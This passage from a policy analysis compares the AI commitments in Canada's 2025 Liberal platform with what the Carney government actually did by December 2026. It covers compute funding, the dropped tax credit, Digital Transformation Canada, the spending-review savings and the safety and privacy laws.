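| AI tax credit for smaller firms | Unspecified measures to "catalyse new investment" |
| AI institutes and flow-through shares | The "hub for science and innovation" |
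| BOREALIS, the defence research bureau | Rebuilding the armed forces and the defence industry |
| Mid-career training benefit | Careers in the skilled trades |
| Tracking AI's effects on jobs and the economy | None |
| Criminal offence for sexual deepfakes | None |

Omitting these promises from the throne speech did not withdraw them, because a government can still introduce measures that the speech does not mention. Federal officials also continued to treat the platform as a list of commitments. PrairiesCan, the federal development agency for the Prairie provinces, described itself in its *Introduction deck* as "ready to deliver on the Government's platform commitments".

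### The new minister and the mandate letter

On 13 May, two weeks before the Speech, Carney made Evan Solomon Canada's first minister of artificial intelligence and digital innovation. The industry minister had previously been responsible for most AI matters, Karadeglija reported. Solomon, a former television host at CBC and CTV, had just won his first election, in Toronto Centre. He also took charge of the federal development agency for southern Ontario, according to BetaKit.

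Solomon's appointment as AI minister left it unclear who would bring AI into government. Carney had also renamed the procurement portfolio to include "government transformation", and the Treasury Board remained responsible for the public service's AI strategy. When AI in government came up in the House of Commons on 12 June, Treasury Board president Shafqat Ali promised that AI would improve productivity and services, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. Experts welcomed Solomon's appointment but asked how he would share responsibility for digital matters with his colleagues, according to The Canadian Press' *Former journalist Evan Solomon named first-ever federal AI minister* (2025).

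A mandate letter, in which a prime minister tells a minister what to achieve, might have answered that question. But BIV's *Carney says single government mandate letter reflects a 'unified mission'* (2025) reports that Carney sent his whole cabinet a single letter on 21 May. Solomon therefore got no published list of tasks. Carney asked all ministers to work out for themselves how they could contribute and how to measure their results.

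Carney mentioned AI twice in the letter (Office of the Prime Minister, 2025). He wrote that government had to raise its own productivity by "deploying AI at scale", concentrating on results and using public money to attract private investment. He also wrote that AI and new infrastructure would create opportunities for "millions of Canadians to find new rewarding careers", provided they could get training in time. He did not mention data centres, the tax credit or the Office of Digital Transformation, and none of his seven priorities for the government names AI. AI in government would fit under the seventh, spending less on government operations.

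The Liberals had already written in their platform that efforts to make government more efficient must include AI, although they said only that the new office's work "could" involve it. Carney now asked for AI "at scale", but BetaKit observed that he still did not explain how it would change the work of government. Tobi Lütke, the head of the Canadian e-commerce company Shopify, replied "well said". Lütke had recently told his own teams to prove that AI could not do a task before they asked for more staff, a rule Carney did not set for departments.

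The public was less united. Political scientists Andrea Lawlor and Marc André Bodet surveyed 2,000 Canadians in May and published the results in Policy Options. They found that 42% supported using AI to clear bottlenecks in government services and 32% opposed it. Sixty-seven percent wanted a significantly smaller public service, and they were more likely to support AI. Lawlor and Bodet described Solomon's appointment as a response to the mandate letter, but he had taken office eight days before Carney sent it.

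### Why the Speech left AI out

The occasion partly explains what the Speech left out. Smith and colleagues wrote that the trade war "loomed over everything" in it, and *King Charles III Delivers Speech from the Throne*, by the consultancy StrategyCorp, called Carney's invitation to the King "a calculated move". The royal visit was a chance to talk about sovereignty while the American president was threatening Canada's independence, and tax credits for software would have suited that purpose poorly.

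But the speech was detailed enough to have included a sentence on AI. In it, the government promised to add 1,000 federal police personnel, double loan guarantees for Indigenous communities to $10 billion, and deploy dog teams to help stop smuggling at the border. It named two of the platform's five new agencies, the Major Federal Project Office and Build Canada Homes, but not the Office of Digital Transformation or BOREALIS. Royal ceremony does not rule out the subject either. *King's Speech* (Davies, 2024) reported that AI got a brief mention when Charles read the new British government's programme in July 2024.

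Another possibility is that Carney did not think AI was important. Its absence from the seven priorities supports this, but the new ministry and the words "at scale" suggest otherwise. Even the CCPA, which was sceptical of the government's plans, wrote in its *Alternative Federal Budget 2026* that AI was clearly "a top priority" for Carney. It could not tell, however, what his AI minister was supposed to do.

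The best evidence that Carney regarded AI as part of the technology promised in the Speech is his reply to it in the House of Commons on 29 May. In the openparliament.ca transcript, he repeats the promise to balance the operating budget by, among other things, "deploying technology to boost public sector productivity". In the next sentence he says that government must become much more productive "by deploying AI at scale", which is almost the same wording as in the mandate letter. The Speech itself does not include the commitment to use AI "at scale".

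This explains why the speech left out AI in government, but not why it left out AI in the rest of the economy. Carney did not mention data centres, the tax credit or the AI institutes in his reply either. The government may have meant to include them among its measures to "catalyse new investment", but that phrase could cover almost any business policy. These promises may well have mattered less to Carney in May 2025 than trade, housing and defence.

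## What became of the promises by December 2026

By December 2026 Carney's government had acted on most of the platform's AI promises, though often with less money or by different means. It had apparently made no progress on the tax credit for smaller firms or the training benefit for workers, the two measures with the clearest terms in the platform.

| Promise | What the government did | Status |
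|---|---|---|
| AI data centres and compute | Mostly existing money for public compute; $700 million more to help firms pay for compute; a 500-megawatt pledge | Partly kept |
| 20% AI tax credit | Set a target for AI adoption instead | Apparently dropped |
| Double commercialization funding for the AI institutes | Continued funding at about the old level | No sign of the increase |
| Flow-through shares for start-ups | Proposed tax relief for people who sell a business | Different tool |
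| Mid-career training benefit | Launched a platform for free and low-cost courses; promised to assess existing training | No sign of the benefit |
| Tracking AI's effects | Gave the task to Statistics Canada | Begun, with no new money |
| Office of Digital Transformation | Launched Digital Transformation Canada | Kept, under another name |
| $28 billion in productivity savings | Planned about $32 billion in cuts over the same three years | AI's share unknown |
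| BOREALIS, the defence research bureau | Left it out of the June 2026 list of AI measures | Unclear |
| Criminal offence for sexual deepfakes | Introduced a bill in December 2025 | Bill introduced |

### Computing power

The government presented its first budget in November 2025 under the platform's title, Canada Strong. The budget proposed $925.6 million over five years for large public AI computing systems, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing that officials wrote for Solomon to use in the House of Commons. Only $125.6 million of this was new, because the government had already provided for the other $800 million. That $800 million probably came from two items in Trudeau's compute strategy that add up to the same amount: $705 million for a Canadian-owned supercomputer and $95 million for a secure computing facility.

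The platform promised $2.5 billion in new money, to be spent within two years on AI, including computing power, and on broadband and mobile networks. The budget provided $925.6 million over five years for computing power alone, mainly for research. Only part of that was new money, equal to 5% of the promised sum, but this comparison overstates the shortfall because some of the promised money was for broadband.

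The government added $700 million to the AI Compute Access Fund through AI for All, the national AI strategy that Carney launched on 4 June 2026. Trudeau had created the fund with $300 million to help Canadian companies pay for computing time. The addition brought new federal money for compute to about $826 million, or a third of the $2.5 billion. But the fund pays for the use of data centres rather than their construction, which is what the platform had promised.

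*Feds will now pay 80 percent of costs* (Riehl, 2026) reported that the fund had committed $118 million to 89 companies by late November. The fund is open to companies with fewer than 500 employees that develop AI products, but not to those that only want to use them. It covers up to half of a company's computing costs, and on 26 November Solomon raised the share to 80% for companies that buy from a Canadian-owned provider. The previous rate for Canadian providers was 67%.

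A company with a $1 million computing bill would itself pay $500,000 with an American provider but only $200,000 with a Canadian one. A Canadian provider could therefore charge up to two and a half times as much as an American one without the customer paying more. Under the old rate, it could charge about one and a half times as much. The new rate goes some way towards the Buy Canadian rule that Bergen and Angel had wanted for the tax credit. It also gives "sovereign" a clearer meaning than the platform did. Solomon said he wanted to support infrastructure "owned, operated, and governed in Canada", which means more than having the building on Canadian soil.

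For construction, the government first looked for private projects to support. It invited proposals for data centres that could draw more than 100 megawatts of electricity, would serve Canadian clients and would meet strict sovereignty requirements. It had received over 160 proposals by the February 2026 deadline and was still assessing them in June against seven criteria, including sovereignty, energy, Indigenous participation and cost.

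Developers proposed far more AI data-centre capacity than Canada has. Even at the minimum size of 100 megawatts each, 160 projects would draw 16,000 megawatts, while the Boston Consulting Group puts the country's current capacity at 300 megawatts. Some proposals will overlap and many will never get built, but developers were clearly interested. The government wrote in AI for All that the power available for large AI projects "is limited today", which was also the platform's weak point.

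In the budget of 5 November 2026, titled Masters of Our Destiny, the government promised to give Canadian AI companies access to 500 megawatts of sovereign compute. It plans to do this mainly through guarantees. Data-centre developers need large, reliable customers before banks will lend to them, so they prefer an established foreign company to a Canadian start-up that might fail. *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government's 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge* (Scott, 2026) reported that Ottawa seems to want to group start-ups together and guarantee their purchases, covering the gap if one could not pay.

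Sean Mullin, a former economic adviser to the prime minister who helped design the 2024 compute strategy, told Scott that 500 megawatts was a reasonable target, though it might be only a small share of demand by 2028 or 2029. Guarantees could cost little if AI demand stays high, but if demand collapses, the government could owe a great deal for compute that nobody wants. The details were still under development in November.

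In *Did the budget forget the internet… again?*, Canadian Shield Institute researcher Osborne (2026) objected that the budget did not define "sovereign AI compute" and noted that Canada has a poor record of keeping the dominant American providers out of such schemes. The Cohere award, which paid for capacity in an American company's data centre, supports the complaint. Solomon's ownership test for the access fund three weeks later partly addressed it, but the test applies to a different program.

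Ottawa has also tried to limit the local harms of data centres. *AI giants sign federal pledge that Canadian data centres will bring benefits* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that 23 companies and organizations, including Anthropic, Bell, Cohere, Google and Meta, signed a federal accord in September promising that their facilities would not raise power prices or waste water. Google and Meta's participation suggests that the government still wanted American data centres in Canada, as Carney had in February 2025, even as it paid Canadian firms to use Canadian ones.

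### Businesses and start-ups

There is no sign that the 20% tax credit became law. Solomon's officials left it out of their June 2026 list of AI measures, which covers the 2025 budget, and the Prime Minister did not mention it in his announcement of AI for All. BetaKit reported in *AI strategy pillars, new SMB procurement program revealed* (2026) that the April 2026 economic update had little new for the technology industry beyond a preview of the strategy and a procurement program for smaller firms. The most prominent measure in Department of Finance Canada's *Budget 2026* (2026) is a general "Productivity Mega Deduction" for business investment.

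Smaller firms may get help from a reported $500 million in AI financing from the Business Development Bank of Canada, a federal lender, but they would have to repay these loans with interest. The credit promised in the platform would have given a firm that spent $50,000 on AI software $10,000 of public money to keep. A $50,000 loan would cover the whole bill at the start, which helps a firm that is short of cash and confident the software will pay off. The credit would have done more for a firm that doubted the project was worth the price. The $500 million is also not comparable to the $400 million the Liberals budgeted for the credit, because they would have given that money away, while a lender expects to get most of its money back.

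In AI for All, the government set a target of raising the share of businesses using AI from 12% to 60% by 2034. The 12% figure is Statistics Canada's estimate for the year to mid-2025, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026). About 8% of Canada's small and medium-sized firms used AI, compared with 26% in Germany and 18% in France.

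The target requires adoption to rise by more than five percentage points a year. But only 14.5% of businesses planned to use AI by mid-2026, an increase of 2.5 points. At that pace, adoption would reach about 35% in 2034. It could well speed up as AI improves, and nearly half of small-business owners have already tried generative AI. That would make the target easier to meet, but productivity might not rise much, because a firm could count as a user after adding one tool that changes little.

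The government expects AI for All to support a 3% increase in GDP, which it puts at nearly $200 billion. Canada's economy is worth a little over $3 trillion a year, so 3% of it is about $100 billion. The larger figure would have to combine gains over several years or refer to a much bigger future economy, and the government did not say which in its list of expected outcomes.

The strategy also weakens the case for the promised credit, probably unintentionally. It identifies low AI literacy and low trust as "the binding constraints" on adoption. In a survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, Canada ranked 44th of 47 countries for AI training and literacy and 42nd for trust in AI. If the strategy is right about the constraints, cutting the price of AI by a fifth would not have persuaded many hesitant firms to adopt it.

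During the leadership campaign Carney had promised to work with the provinces on AI in health care, education and construction. Health care got the most attention, with $200 million for projects to improve patients' health. In education, the government promised AI agents for every post-secondary student and training for more than 3,000 teachers. Construction is not among the strategy's five priority sectors.

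The three AI institutes were getting $24 million over two years for commercialization, starting in 2025-26. Trudeau's government had already announced this funding in December 2024, and at $12 million a year it was about what the institutes received before. The officials' note does not mention the extra $12 million a year that the Liberals promised. AI for All gives the institutes a larger role in teaching people about AI, which is useful but different from linking researchers with companies.

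The 2026 budget contains a different tax break for start-ups from the flow-through shares the Liberals promised. Under the Canada Growth Incentive, entrepreneurs would pay no tax on up to $15 million in gains from selling a business, and investors would in some cases have up to five years to reinvest their profits before tax came due. McIntyre (2026), in *Tech CEOs and investors get big tax breaks in a Liberal budget*, put the cost at $715 million over five years. The Liberals had budgeted $2.1 billion over four years for the flow-through shares.

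Unlike flow-through shares, which reward spending, the new incentive gives entrepreneurs an exemption that benefits them only if they sell at a profit. It is less help to a young company that needs cash now, since the reward may be ten years away. Neither measure is specific to AI.

### Workers and measurement

The $15,000 training benefit is missing from the strategy's chapter on skills. For mid-career workers, the government promised only to "assess training and upskill offerings" and expand employer-led training. The 2025 budget had provided $50 million over five years to add AI-powered matching to the federal Job Bank, and the government had launched a website that directs adults to free or cheap short courses. Such courses may suit someone learning a new tool, but they are a poor substitute for the benefit if a worker has to change occupation. In the April 2026 update, the Department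 of Finance Canada's *Chapter 2* (2026) put skilled trades and apprenticeships at the centre of its plans for workers.

The strategy offers more to people starting their careers. The government promised up to 90,000 AI-related jobs and work placements for young Canadians by 2031, half of them through two existing programs, Canada Summer Jobs and the Student Work Placement Program. It also projected that AI adoption would create 250,000 new jobs. It did not estimate how many jobs AI might eliminate, although it acknowledged that entry-level roles were "shrinking".

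Statistics Canada would count those losses. In the 2025 budget, the government proposed $4.5 million a year, with no end date, for the agency's Artificial Intelligence and Technology Measurement Program. The money has to come from the department's existing resources, so the agency must do less of something else. Under AI for All, the program will track AI's effects on society, jobs and the economy, so the platform's vague promise now has a responsible agency and a budget. It is doubtful that the tracking will be "in real-time", as the Liberals promised, because AI for All, published in June 2026, relied on adoption figures for the year to mid-2025.

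### The digital office and the search for savings

The government took almost a year and a half to create the promised Office of Digital Transformation. In the November 2025 budget, Finance Minister Champagne confirmed that the office would lead AI adoption across government, with a preference for "made-in-Canada sovereign AI tools", according to Global Government Forum's *Canada Budget sets out plans to modernise government*. The government had already signed an agreement with Cohere that August to explore where the company's tools could improve public services.

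Carney launched the organization on 3 September 2026 as Digital Transformation Canada and chose Patrick Pichette, a former chief financial officer of Google, to run it. It combines Shared Services Canada, which runs much of the government's information technology, with the Canadian Digital Service and parts of two other departments, according to *Prime Minister Carney launches Digital Transformation Canada* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). This partly answers the criticism that existing departments already did this work, because the new body absorbs some of them. The launch also settled that the organization reports to Joël Lightbound, the minister responsible for government transformation and procurement, not to Solomon.

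The 2026 budget provided $1 billion over five years for a Government Transformation Fund and roughly $20 million for fellowships that bring in outside experts. The fund is for technology projects that improve services and make the public service more productive. Osborne complained that the government had not said which projects it would pay for, and that the money could go to in-house Canadian systems or to renting more foreign software.

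The government also dropped its plan to only cap the public service and turned to job cuts, as the CCPA had predicted. By November 2026, it was "on track" to shrink the workforce by 10% by 2029, according to *Feds to spend $1 billion on digital transformation of public service* (Pringle, 2026).

The planned savings turned out slightly larger than promised. Department of Finance Canada's *Annex 3* to the 2025 budget breaks down the spending review in millions of dollars. The totals for the last two years are sums of the three categories, and the bottom row gives the platform's figures for comparison:

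| Planned savings | 2026-27 | 2027-28 | 2028-29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modernising government operations | 5,530 | 6,179 | 6,950 |
| Streamlining program delivery | 161 | 345 | 488 |
| Recalibrating government programs | 2,863 | 3,856 | 5,404 |
| Total | 8,553 | 10,380 | 12,842 |
| Platform's productivity savings | 6,000 | 9,000 | 13,000 |

The cuts total about $31.8 billion over the three years, which on paper exceeds the platform's $28 billion target, as Carney had said he expected. But more than a third of the total comes from changes to government programs, which most people would not call "increased government productivity".

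Any savings from AI are most likely in the first category, which is worth $18.7 billion over the three years. The department did not list them separately, and the category can include ordinary staff cuts. AI is also unlikely to account for much of the early savings because of the timing. The government planned to save $5.5 billion on its operations in the fiscal year that began in April 2026, but it launched Digital Transformation Canada five months into that year and announced the $1 billion fund two months later.

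### Trust, safety and the law

AI for All differs most from the campaign in its treatment of risk. Carney and the Liberals had written mainly about the danger of falling behind. The strategy makes protecting Canadians the first of its six pillars and says that "the risks of AI are real". It lists deepfakes, election disinformation, biased hiring and lending decisions, and cyber and national security threats from the most advanced systems. In his foreword, Solomon wrote that AI raises "hard questions about job security, privacy, sustainability, sovereignty, and trust".

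The government's reason for the change is partly economic. It argues that people will not use technology they consider dangerous, so safety will speed up adoption. It had grounds for concern, since 36% of Canadians thought AI was harmful to society, 34% thought it was good, and half saw it as a threat to humanity. But the argument works best for risks that customers notice. A company can win their trust with a reliable chatbot while they remain unaware of the risks of a more powerful system, such as its usefulness for cyberattacks.

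The government said its promised privacy and online safety laws would give people more control over their data, protect children and limit surveillance pricing, in which a seller uses personal information to set each customer's price. It said the laws would also make platforms and chatbot companies answerable for online harms. It had already introduced the Protecting Victims Act in December 2025, which would fulfill the Liberals' promise to ban the distribution of sexual deepfakes without the subject's consent.

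None of this replaces AIDA. In June 2026, Solomon's officials wrote talking points for him noting that existing privacy, copyright, criminal and sectoral laws already apply to AI, and naming data and privacy as "a key regulatory focus". For powerful AI systems, the government relies mostly on research and cooperation. It promised the Canadian AI Safety Institute another $50 million to study risks and evaluate models, matching the amount with which Trudeau's government founded it. It also plans a certification scheme for trustworthy products and will work with leading AI companies on security threats. None of the actions in the strategy's safety chapter would require a company to test a powerful system before releasing it.

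Critics wanted more detail. BetaKit counted $2.3 billion in spending in the strategy but found few details on the new privacy rules. That complaint is now somewhat less valid, because by November 2026 the government had new privacy and online harms bills, and in the budget it proposed $176.3 million over five years for a commission to enforce both. Osborne still thought the sums showed Carney's priorities, and contrasted them with $50 billion for the electricity grid. The comparison is a little unfair, because power lines cost far more than regulators, and data centres need the electricity.

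The government has responded to demands for detail by saying that AI changes too quickly for a fixed plan. The strategy says its methods "must adapt as the world changes" and includes "a commitment to dynamism". This is a good reason not to settle every program five years ahead, but a weaker one for leaving sovereign compute undefined or publishing savings targets without saying how much AI should contribute. The main targets for jobs and business adoption fall in 2031 and 2034, after the next federal election is due.
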